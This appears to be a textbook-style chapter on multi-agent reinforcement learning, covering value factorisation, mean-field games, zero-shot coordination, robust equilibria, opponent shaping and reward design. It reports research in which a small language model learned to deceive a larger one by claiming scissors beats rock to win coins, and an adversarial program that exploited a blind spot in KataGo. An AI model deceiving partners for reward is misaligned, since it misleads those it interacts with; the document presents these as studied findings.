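The coordinator's calculation also requires a model of the environment. Jordan and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that, under strong conditions, agents that get only noisy observations of their own states can learn an approximate equilibrium without a model, communicating or observing one another. The game must be a Markov potential game in which each agent has its own state and affects the others only through their rewards.

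When each agent has a separate state, much of the nesting disappears, because an agent can learn nothing about its own state from the other agents' histories. It still needs to know how the other agents affect its reward, but it can learn their average effect.

Each agent bases its decisions on a window of its last m observations and the actions between them. In each learning round, it plays a batch of episodes with a fixed policy and some random exploration, estimates the average reward and the next window for each choice, and works out the value of its actions. It then shifts its policy part of the way towards the best actions. This partial shift avoids the cycle in which the two robots at the door kept switching together.

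A short window is enough only if old information loses its value. The proof assumes that if an agent starts with two different beliefs and then sees the same new observation after the same action, the difference between the beliefs shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ρ. This requires states that mix well and observations that are noisy enough. Over H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, using windows instead of full histories changes a value by at most

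4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1).

With H = 50 and ρ = 0.5, keeping this error below 0.1 requires a window of 18 observations. Even with two possible observations and two possible actions, there are 2³⁵ such windows, or about 34 billion.

The data and computation required are quasi-polynomial and don't grow exponentially with the number of agents, provided that the agents' policies visit the windows that matter to a best response often enough. At least one joint policy during the run is guaranteed to be close to an equilibrium, but it may not be the last one. In simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative grid world, the learners converged, and longer windows gave better approximations.

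### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Engineers usually train a team in simulation, where the learning algorithm has access to the full state and all agents' actions, even if the finished machines don't. **Centralised training with decentralised execution** uses this information during training, but each agent learns a policy that needs only its own history. QMIX and MAPPO are widely used methods of this type.

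**QMIX**, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learns one value for the whole team but builds it from separate scores:

1. Each agent has a neural network that gives a score Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) to each of its actions, based on its own history hᵢ.
2. During training, a mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into an estimate Q_tot of the team's value. The mixing weights depend on the full state but are never negative, so raising any agent's score can't lower Q_tot.
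3. Training moves Q_tot towards r + γ max Q_tot(s′, a′), the observed reward plus the discounted estimate of the best value from the next state.
4. After training, the engineer discards the mixing network, and each agent picks its highest-scoring action.

Because of the condition in step 2, the agents' separate choices also maximise Q_tot. Ten agents with five actions each can find the best joint action by comparing 50 scores instead of nearly ten million combinations.

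This condition also means that QMIX can't represent games in which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what the others are doing at the same moment. In the climbing game from the previous section, A is agent 1's best action if agent 2 plays A and its worst if agent 2 plays B, so no set of scores fits the table. A simpler method, VDN, adds the agents' scores. If the agents try all nine joint actions equally often, the best additive fit gives C the highest score for both agents, so they both choose C and get 5 instead of 11. Rashid and colleagues cite later work showing that QMIX's restriction can also keep it from reaching an optimal policy, and that more random exploration makes this worse.

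**MAPPO** is an actor-critic method whose critic uses the full state to predict the team's future reward. If the result after an agent's action is better than predicted, training makes that action more likely given the agent's history. Let w be the action's new probability divided by its old one, and let G be the amount by which the result beat the prediction. The agent's network maximises the average of

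min( wG, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) G ),

where clip keeps w between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit, so one batch of data can't change the policy too much. The engineer discards the critic after training. IPPO is the same method with a separate critic for each agent.

MAPPO doesn't restrict the form of the team's value, but its agents still improve in small steps, so they can stop at an inferior equilibrium, as gradient learners do in the climbing game.

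### What recent benchmarks show

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven methods on team tasks. The table gives scores averaged over five training runs, using the best policy from each run.

| Task | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 2 agents on a 12 × 12 grid | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Foraging, 8 agents on a 25 × 25 grid | 0.02 | 0.41 |
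| Cooperative Pong | 199.6 | 13.2 |
| Small warehouse, 4 agents, hard version | 0.01 | 4.14 |
| Overcooked, ring-shaped kitchen | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Neither method is better on every task, and both failed in the ring-shaped kitchen, as did the other eight methods scored there. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that methods that combine separate scores get worse as the number of agents grows. The foraging results are weak evidence for this, because the grid grew along with the number of agents. A task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks is a better test. QPLEX, a relative of QMIX, had the best average score of the eleven methods on that task when there were four agents and the worst when there were eight.

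A high score doesn't show that agents have learned to reason about what they can't see. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without memory on 37 benchmark scenarios, five of which are fully observable. Memory gave a significant advantage in 16 of the other 32. It made no significant difference in the card game Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards. This may reflect a weakness of the algorithms rather than an easy task, since Tessera and colleagues note that neither method made good use of memory there.

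*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) had already argued that many benchmarks, including the combat benchmark SMAX, don't demand memory. Tessera and colleagues found that memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps they tested, so the conclusion depends on the scenarios and training set-up.

These comparisons also don't show whether the trained teams are at an equilibrium. The convergence proofs for potential games don't show this either, because they don't cover neural networks trained on partial observations. An engineer can test for equilibrium by freezing all agents but one and training that one further. Any improvement is a lower bound on what that agent can gain by deviating. A team can pass this test without achieving its best possible score. For example, rescuers who follow their signals despite a penalty of −20 would pass, although they could do better by agreeing on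 a door.

### Mean-field games

In a group of thousands, an agent cannot realistically track what every other agent has seen, but it may not need to. Suppose there are N similar agents, each with its own state x and action a. Suppose also that the others affect an agent's reward r(x, a, μ) and transitions P(x′ | x, a, μ) only through μ, the distribution of states or actions across the population. As N grows, the agents' independent random choices average out, and μ follows a predictable path. An agent then needs to observe only its own state and the time.

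A **mean-field equilibrium** is a policy π and a path μ₀, μ₁, … such that:

- π is a best response for an agent that takes the path as given, which makes its problem an ordinary MDP;
- the population follows this path if everyone uses π.

Huang, Malhamé and Caines, and separately Lasry and Lions, introduced mean-field games in 2006. A simple way to look for an equilibrium is to guess a path for the population's distribution, solve a single agent's MDP given that path, compute the path that the resulting policy produces, and repeat. This can cycle, as simultaneous best responses do in the door example.

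For example, many robots choose between two charging areas. Area A gives each robot a reward of 1 minus the share of robots that choose it, and area B always gives 0.4. In equilibrium, 60% choose A, and every robot gets 0.4. A planner would send only 30% to A, which would raise the average reward to 0.49. Each robot ignores the small loss it causes the others, so the mean-field equilibrium isn't the best result for the group.

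The approximation error for a finite group is usually of order 1/√N. If each agent is independently in some state with probability p, the share of agents in that state typically differs from p by

√( p(1 − p)/N ).

For p = 0.5, this is 0.05 with 100 agents and 0.005 with 10,000. If rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with μ, the error in an agent's value and the most it can gain by leaving the mean-field policy are both of this order. Reducing the error to a tenth then takes a hundred times as many agents. The error can be smaller. With 100 robots that each choose A with probability 0.6, a robot would gain only 0.0024 by always choosing B, because the reward is linear in the share and the random variation cancels on average.

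The size of the error also depends on how strongly agents react to the population. If a small difference in μ grows by 20% per step, it is 237 times as large after 30 steps, so keeping the error small may take a far larger group for a long task than for a short one.

The approximation can fail completely if rewards or transitions jump at a threshold. Suppose a bridge closes when more than half the robots try to cross, and each tries with probability one half. In the mean-field model exactly half try, so the bridge never closes. With 100 robots it closes 46% of the time, and with 10,000 it closes 49.6% of the time, so adding robots slightly increases the error.

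Random variation also doesn't average out if one event affects everyone. If a storm sends all the robots home at once, μ remains random however many robots there are, and the policy has to account for the storm. The basic model also fails if one agent, such as a central dispatcher, has a large influence on the rest, or if each agent interacts with only a few neighbours in a network. If there are several types of agent, the model needs a separate distribution for each type, and each type needs enough members for its average to be reliable.

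## Choosing among equilibria and meeting agents that do not follow them

Playing an equilibrium policy is a good choice only if the other agents play their parts in the same equilibrium, and they may not. Agents trained separately can settle on different equilibria, like the two robots at the door. A partner, especially a human one, may make mistakes or want something the model leaves out. An opponent may search for situations that the agent handles badly.

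### Agents trained apart

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints to tell each other what to play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents by self-play, varying only the network architecture and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with one another. One agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

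Pairing agents from separate training runs is called cross-play. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the team's expected reward when one agent plays π₁ and the other π₂. For joint policies π and π′ from two runs, the cross-play score is

XP(π, π′) = ½ [ J(π₁, π′₂) + J(π′₁, π₂) ].

If agents score much higher in self-play than in cross-play, they are relying on arbitrary conventions.

Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, discourages such conventions. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. In self-play, a pair learns to agree on one of the nine and gets 1. But two agents from separate runs pick the same one of the nine only a ninth of the time, so their average reward is 0.11. They would do much better with the tenth lever, the only one with a different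 reward.

Let Φ be the set of the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. Other-Play maximises

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from Φ. If an agent pulls the tenth lever with probability x, its relabelled partner does too, and spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other nine. The expected payoff is 0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9, which is highest at x = 1.

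Hu and colleagues proved that this objective equals the payoff when both agents relabel independently at random. Designers who share no labels can't avoid such mismatches, so Other-Play is the best learning rule they can agree on. It is also an equilibrium among learning rules, because if one designer uses it, the other can't gain by using a different rule.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are permutations of the card colours, so Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each agent in every training game. This raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. When the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, the cross-play score rose to 22.07. Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent.

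Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it doesn't remove every private convention. For example, two agents can still agree that any colour hint means "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play in three-player Hanabi. The paper's own method makes each agent interpret past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, so those actions can't acquire private meanings. With this method, the gap between self-play and cross-play was much smaller.

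Researchers usually measure cross-play between runs of a single program, although independent designers would write different programs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this matters by varying implementation details of Other-Play in the card game Yokai. Eleven versions learned to play competently, and their agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The small difference is reassuring, but the test covers one game and one method, and it assumes that all the designers have agreed to use Other-Play.

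### Coding agents and shared background

People often coordinate through shared background. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to the same landmark. The theory behind Other-Play excludes such cues, but language models may share them because they learn from similar text.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models coding tools, the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that would play well with unknown partners. The models could test their programs only in self-play. The wording of the instructions varied between runs. The finished programs ran without a language model.

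They had the best cross-play scores in all six kitchens of Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks with limited views prepare and deliver food. In one kitchen where partners have to form a convention during play, programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 scored 218 when paired, while the best of four older training methods scored 23.

The Hanabi results are more mixed. The table shows average scores with four kinds of partner, including a group of bots trained on human games and a bot that follows written conventions used by human players.

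| Agent | Itself | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot with human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same model, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
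| Neural network guided by that program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Agents trained by self-play with extra randomness coordinate almost perfectly with one another but badly with the bots. A high cross-play score within one method is therefore weak evidence that agents can work with unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues' hybrid method, in the last row, trains a neural network by self-play and also rewards it for matching the program's actions. The resulting agents get high scores with one another and good scores with both kinds of bots.

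The models may have known these games from their training data, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens. Its programs still beat the older methods there, and programs from separate runs also worked well together in two newly designed kitchens. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain these results, although a shared background may have helped. Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with live human partners.

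### Partners who make mistakes or want something else

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes can't reduce an equilibrium policy's expected payoff below the value of the game, but a partner's mistakes in a team game hurt both agents.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) demonstrated the problem in the original Overcooked, using a simple model that imitated human players. Agents trained by self-play or in populations did very well when paired with themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with it. A study with real people found a weaker version of the same pattern. The agents designed to play with the human model gained mainly by adapting to what the human did.

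Many later methods train an agent with a more varied set of partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, a designer trains a pool of self-play agents and then trains a new agent to cooperate with all of them. How well this works depends on which agents are in the pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who prefers making tomato soup. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all pursued the highest score, so it had never trained with one that had other preferences. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trains an agent on a deliberately varied set of conventions. In one kitchen in a study with 25 people, this agent was the only one of four to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human.

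Partners are harder to predict when they move out of sight. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, use a generative model of recorded play to create training partners. Their agent also learns to estimate where a hidden partner is and what it will do next. With twelve new simulated partners, the agent scored 249 on an open layout, while the best of six other methods scored 166. On another layout it scored 25.4 against 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error. A study with human players also supported the method.

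*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that variety among partners often isn't enough. Its method blocks some states during training to expose the agent to a wide range of suboptimal partner behaviour, and the paper reports better results, including with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) instead builds simulated partners with human limits on perception and movement. Its agents matched the strongest alternatives in cross-play, but the planned study with people hadn't yet taken place. That study should show whether agents rank in the same order with human partners as they do in cross-play.

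People may also value outcomes differently from the agents in the model. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments, people compare an outcome o with a reference point r, such as what they are used to. With typical parameters, a gain is worth (o − r)^0.88 and a loss −2.25(r − o)^0.88, so a loss of 1 counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of 1. People also overweight small probabilities. A game between such players may have no Nash equilibrium. Fink's existence proof requires a mixture of two best actions to be a best response too, and this can fail for these players.

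In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated seven two-player games between ordinary reward-maximising learners and "humans" with these preferences. Some of the "humans" learned from experience, while others knew the payoffs and assumed the opponent would respond optimally to whatever they did.

In Chicken, where two drivers can swerve or keep going, two of these informed humans always crashed and lost 10 each. Each kept going because it expected the other to swerve in response. A player who maximised expected reward would have done the same under that assumption, so prospect theory doesn't explain the crashes. In a game designed to expose the anomalies of prospect theory, prospect-theory preferences determined nearly half of the choices under two of the three ways of setting the reference point. The learning humans did badly in a game about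 agreeing on a meeting place, but overall neither humans nor ordinary learners had a clear advantage. No real people took part, so the study doesn't show how people would fare against AI agents.

### Opponents who look for weaknesses

In Go, a player who followed an equilibrium policy would win at least half of its games against any opponent, if the players alternated colours and draws were impossible. KataGo, a program trained largely by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and co-authors trained a second program to beat it, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo's policy must therefore be far from an equilibrium.

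Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around some of its own and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones. Human experts learned to use the same trick. Self-play tests a policy only in positions that the program tends to reach against copies of itself, and such rings were probably too rare for KataGo to learn about them.

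Tseng and co-authors tested three defences in 2024. They used a KataGo version trained on examples of these positions, alternated between training new attackers and retraining the program to resist them, and tried a different neural network architecture. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same strategy. Adding past attackers to the training population therefore doesn't guarantee protection against new ones.

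### Equilibria that allow for errors and risk

Another remedy is to use an equilibrium concept that allows for mistakes. In a **quantal response equilibrium**, agents choose better actions more often, but not always the best one. In the most common version, as in decentralised Q-learning, agent i chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(λuᵢ(a)), where uᵢ(a) is that action's expected payoff, given how the others behave. With λ = 0, agents choose uniformly at random. As λ grows, they make fewer mistakes, and the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

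In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare earns 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. If λ is at most 1, there is a single quantal response equilibrium, in which each hunter picks stag half the time and earns 2 on average. If λ is larger, there are three quantal response equilibria. Random mistakes alone can thus remove the problem of choosing an equilibrium, but here the hunters have to make so many that they earn no more than if they always hunted hare.

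Risk aversion has a different effect. A risk-averse agent can value an uncertain payoff u at

−(1/κ) log E[exp(−κu)],

where a larger κ means more caution. A hunter who only cares about the average prefers stag if the partner hunts stag more than 50% of the time. With κ = 1, this threshold rises to 88%. The formula is equivalent to imagining an adversary who can change the partner's probabilities but pays more for larger changes, so it protects the agent against a partner who behaves somewhat differently from what it expects.

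Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combine both ideas. Their algorithm works backwards through the game like Nash-based value iteration, but at each state it computes a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. With enough randomness and risk aversion, this equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the estimated payoffs Q:

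‖π(Q) − π(Q′)‖₁ ≤ (c/m) max |Q − Q′|,

where c is a constant and m grows as the agents become more random or more risk-averse. Nash equilibria have no such guarantee. If two agents earn 1 by both choosing A and α by both choosing B, a rule that picks the better equilibrium switches from A to B as α passes 1, so a tiny error in the estimates can change both policies completely.

Gonzales and colleagues tested the algorithm in a stag hunt on a grid and in Overcooked. In the stag hunt, the most cautious agents learned to hunt hare and earned a team reward of about 20, while less cautious agents learned to hunt stag and earned about 60. The cautious agents kept most of their reward when a partner behaved erratically, but with a reliable partner they earned only a third of what they could have.

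Caution reduced reward less in Overcooked. When the partner took a fixed, useless action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their reward. Agents trained with Nash equilibria, and those that allowed for mistakes but not risk, kept less than 40%, so the improvement came mainly from risk aversion.

### Learning rules that anticipate other learners

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that each follow their own gradient usually learn to defect. Opponent shaping takes into account that an agent's behaviour affects what the others learn, like the row player who taught its partner to choose Right. LOLA, which Foerster and co-authors introduced in 2018, adjusts agent 1's policy parameters θ₁ to increase

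V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)),

its value after the other agent has taken a learning step of size η. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. But the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so LOLA is impractical for large language models.

Advantage Alignment, by Duque and co-authors, is cheaper. An action's advantage is how much more it earns an agent than its policy earns on average from that state. Let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the two agents' advantages at step t. Ordinary policy gradient makes agent 1's action more likely in proportion to A₁(t), and Advantage Alignment uses

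A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

instead, where β sets the strength of the extra term. If agent 1 has recently done well, the sum is positive and the rule favours actions that help agent 2. If it has done badly, the rule favours actions that hurt agent 2. The agent thus learns to return both favours and harm.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues applied this rule to language models in three two-player games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma with disguised action names, a game about dividing items, and Trust-and-Split. In each round of Trust-and-Split, the players receive private rock, paper or scissors hands. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then proposes how many of ten coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total,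 the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Since the winner changes from round to round, both players do best in the long run if they are honest and the winner takes all the coins.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the two players truthfully told each other their hands, then each asked for all the coins. The table shows average rewards per round for versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Piche and colleagues trained the "cooperative" agents to maximise the players' combined reward.

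| Agents | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Unconditional cooperation does best among cooperators but badly against greedy agents. Advantage Alignment loses little against greedy agents and still gets most of the benefit of cooperation when paired with itself, though it somewhat exploits unconditional cooperators.

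Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model against a fixed, much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. The small model learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B was running at low reasoning effort, so the result may not apply to stronger models or higher reasoning effort. A new learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent became cooperative, because cooperation earned it the most.

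The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which a designer has in simulation but usually lacks for a competitor's system.

### Whether equilibrium is the right target

Shoham and colleagues objected in 2006 that researchers often made equilibrium the goal of learning without explaining why. If an agent is meant to do well against the agents it meets, its designer should measure the reward it gets against them. The Hanabi results support this objection. Self-play that converges reaches an equilibrium, yet agents with nearly perfect self-play scores failed when paired with one another. Garrido-Merchán also regards Nash equilibrium as an inadequate learning target in general-sum games. He adds that noisy independent learners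 tend to reach the equilibrium that is safer against a partner's mistakes, even if another gives a higher reward.

One reply is that in two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy's guarantee holds even against an opponent trained to exploit it. KataGo lacked this guarantee, and opponents trained to exploit it could beat it at Go despite its superhuman play. The guarantee doesn't extend to general-sum games, where a partner who departs from the equilibrium can lower both agents' payoffs.

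Fudenberg and Levine replied that a whole population may come to resemble an equilibrium. This matters to a designer whose agents will meet others that keep learning, because the others will change their behaviour whenever they can gain by it. In their test, Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a fixed one, which is a practical way to find out what such learners would do.

Other-Play suggests a third reply: look for an equilibrium among learning rules instead of policies, as in Shoham and colleagues' normative agenda. This gives separate designers a reason to choose compatible methods, but the guarantee holds only if they all adopt the rule and describe the game in the same way. Human partners do neither, so how well an Other-Play agent works with people has to be tested.

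## Designing rewards so that selfish agents reach the group's goal

An engineer who builds all the machines in a group can choose their rewards to serve a group objective W. *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control* (Marden and Shamma, 2017) describes the usual method, which is to give each machine its own reward and a learning rule that leads to an equilibrium of the resulting game. The rewards determine whether that equilibrium is good for the group.

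### Two robots and two sites

Two robots each choose between site A, worth 3, and site B, worth 1. The group earns the value of each site with at least one robot, so it can earn at most 4.

Suppose robots at the same site share its value equally. If both are at A, each gets 1.5, and a robot that moved to B would get only 1. So both stay at A, and the group gets 3.

Now suppose each robot earns only what it adds to the group's total. Two robots at A both earn nothing, because A would still be covered if either one left. One moves to B and earns 1, which brings the group's total to 4.

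The second rule is the *marginal contribution*, which Wolpert and Tumer introduced for reinforcement learning in 1999 under the name "wonderful life utility":

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(a₋ᵢ),

where W(a₋ᵢ) is what the group would earn without agent i. Agent i can't affect this second term, so any change in its action changes its reward and W by the same amount. The game is therefore a potential game whose potential is W itself, and the best joint action is always an equilibrium.

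Rewarding every robot with the whole of W would create the same incentives. But each robot would need information about what happens at every site, and its reward would vary with the choices of robots far away. In the marginal contribution, the terms for sites that a robot doesn't visit cancel out.

### The price of anarchy

In the two-site game, the price of anarchy (the worst equilibrium's result divided by the best possible) is 3/4 with equal sharing and 1 with marginal contributions.

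Rewarding agents for their marginal contributions doesn't always do better. Suppose robot 1 can reach a northern site worth 9 or a middle site worth 10, and robot 2 can reach the middle site or a southern site worth 1. The best allocation sends robot 1 north and robot 2 to the middle, for a total of 19. But if robot 1 is in the middle and robot 2 is in the south, the total is 11 and neither gains by moving. Robot 1's reward would fall from 10 to 9, and robot 2's would fall from 1 to 0 because robot 1 already covers the middle site.

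Equal sharing avoids this trap. Robot 2 would get 5 by joining robot 1 in the middle, so it moves there, and robot 1 then goes north.

A designer usually has to choose the rule before knowing the sites, their values or even the number of robots, and so wants a guarantee that covers every case. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, show how to calculate the best one. Let f(j) be the fraction of a site's value that each robot gets when j robots are there, and let w(j) be 1 if j is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Compare an equilibrium with the best allocation. At any site, some number a of robots are there only in the equilibrium, b only in the best allocation, and x in both. Choose f and a number μ so that, for all possible a, b and x,

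w(b + x) ≤ μ w(a + x) − a f(a + x) + b f(a + x + 1).

When we multiply this by each site's value and add up the sites, the left side becomes the best possible total, and the first term on the right becomes μ times the equilibrium total. The other two terms add up to the sum of the gains each robot would get by switching alone to its part in the best allocation. No robot can gain by switching alone from an equilibrium, so this sum is at most zero, and the equilibrium total is at least 1/μ of the best total.

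Minimising μ is a linear program with n + 1 unknowns for n robots, and Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the resulting guarantee is exact. For two robots, the solution is equal sharing, f(2) = 1/2, with a guarantee of 2/3. The two-site game reaches this limit if A is worth 2 instead of 3. As the number of robots grows, the guarantee for equal sharing falls towards 1/2, while the best rule keeps 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. That rule gives two robots at the same site 41.8% of its value each, and three robots 25.4% each.

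| | Equal sharing | Marginal contribution | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites, worst equilibrium | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Three sites, worst equilibrium | 19 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| Guarantee for the worst equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Guarantee for the best equilibrium | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

The last row is the *price of stability*, which compares the best equilibrium with the best possible result. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) proves that guarantees for the best and worst equilibria conflict. If a robot knows only the values of the sites it can reach and how many robots are at each, any rule that guarantees 0.63 of the best possible result at the worst equilibrium can guarantee no more than 0.63 at the best one. Any rule that always makes the optimum an equilibrium guarantees at most 0.5 at the worst. Rewarding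 every robot with the whole of W is subject to the same limit.

If the robots also learn roughly the highest value among the uncovered sites, Ramaswamy and colleagues show that rewards can guarantee about 63% of the best possible total value at the worst equilibrium and all of it at the best. No fast centralised algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in the worst case unless P = NP, so letting the robots decide separately does not weaken that guarantee. These results apply only once the robots reach an equilibrium, and in some games of this kind finding one is computationally hard.

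### When the rewards must add up

Some designs have to be *budget-balanced*, meaning that the agents' rewards always sum to W. Marginal contributions don't meet this condition, since two robots at A earn nothing in total although the group earns 3. Companies that share the cost of a network need budget balance because someone has to pay the whole bill. Software agents usually don't, since their rewards are only numbers in a program.

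The best-known budget-balanced rule is the Shapley value. It gives each agent the amount it adds when it joins the others at a site, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. Suppose robot 1 alone would earn 4 at a site, robot 2 alone would earn 2, and both together would earn 5. Robot 1 adds 4 if it arrives first and 3 if it arrives second, so it gets 3.5. Robot 2 gets the remaining 1.5. If the total reward depends only on the number of robots at the site, the Shapley value splits it equally.

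Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, studied which rules for sharing a resource's value among its users guarantee a pure equilibrium, in which no agent randomises. They fixed how each resource's value depends on its users and required the guarantee to hold whatever resources and options the agents have. The only budget-balanced rules that meet this requirement are versions of the Shapley value in which agents may have different weights or priorities. These rules all produce potential games, in a slightly broader sense that allows for the weights. Rules that meet the requirement without budget balance are weighted Shapley values for some other value function, so they produce the same kind of games. A designer who wants this guarantee therefore has no reason to look beyond potential games, although a designer with one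 particular game in mind might still benefit from doing so.

Budget balance can require a lot of computation, since an agent's Shapley value at a resource with 20 users can depend on over 500,000 marginal contributions. It also limits efficiency. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, Marden and Wierman (2013) prove that no local, budget-balanced rule of this kind can ensure that the best allocation is an equilibrium.

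For example, suppose robot 1 has priority and always takes the full value of a shared site. In the two-site game, robot 2 then leaves A for B, and the group gets 4. In the three-site game, however, robot 1 takes the middle site because 10 is more than 9, and robot 2 has to go south. The group gets 11, and this is the only equilibrium. Giving robot 2 priority would fix this case, but the designer doesn't know in advance which robot should have it.

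### Log-linear learning

Marginal contributions make the best allocation an equilibrium, but most learning rules can stop at a worse one. Log-linear learning is a rule that eventually favours the best. At each step, one agent chosen at random may change its action while the others repeat theirs. It picks action aᵢ with probability

exp(β Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(β Uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)).

This has the same form as the choice rule in a quantal response equilibrium, with β in place of λ, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. In a potential game with potential Φ, the share of time that the agents spend at joint action a approaches

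μ(a) = exp(β Φ(a)) / Σ_c exp(β Φ(c)).

To see why, take two joint actions a and a′ that differ only in agent i's choice. The agent is exp(β[Uᵢ(a′) − Uᵢ(a)]) times as likely to move from a to a′ as from a′ to a. In a potential game, this ratio equals exp(β[Φ(a′) − Φ(a)]), which is μ(a′)/μ(a). With the shares of time given by μ, moves in the two directions balance, so the shares stay constant. As β grows, the agents spend almost all their time at the joint actions with the highest potential.

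In the climbing game, each agent gets 11 if both choose A, but gradient learners stopped at an outcome that pays 7. Log-linear learners can leave that outcome because they sometimes make mistakes, which let them pass through the lower-paying outcomes on the way to 11. The table shows how long this takes on average.

| β | Share of time at 11 in the long run | Average steps to get from 7 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
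| 0.5 | 78% | 150 |
| 1 | 97% | 3,300 |
| 2 | 99.96% | 2.8 million |

The agents need a high β to stay at the best outcome and a low β to find it. One compromise is to start with a low β and raise it gradually. The theory guarantees convergence to the best outcome if β grows only as fast as the logarithm of time, which is very slow.

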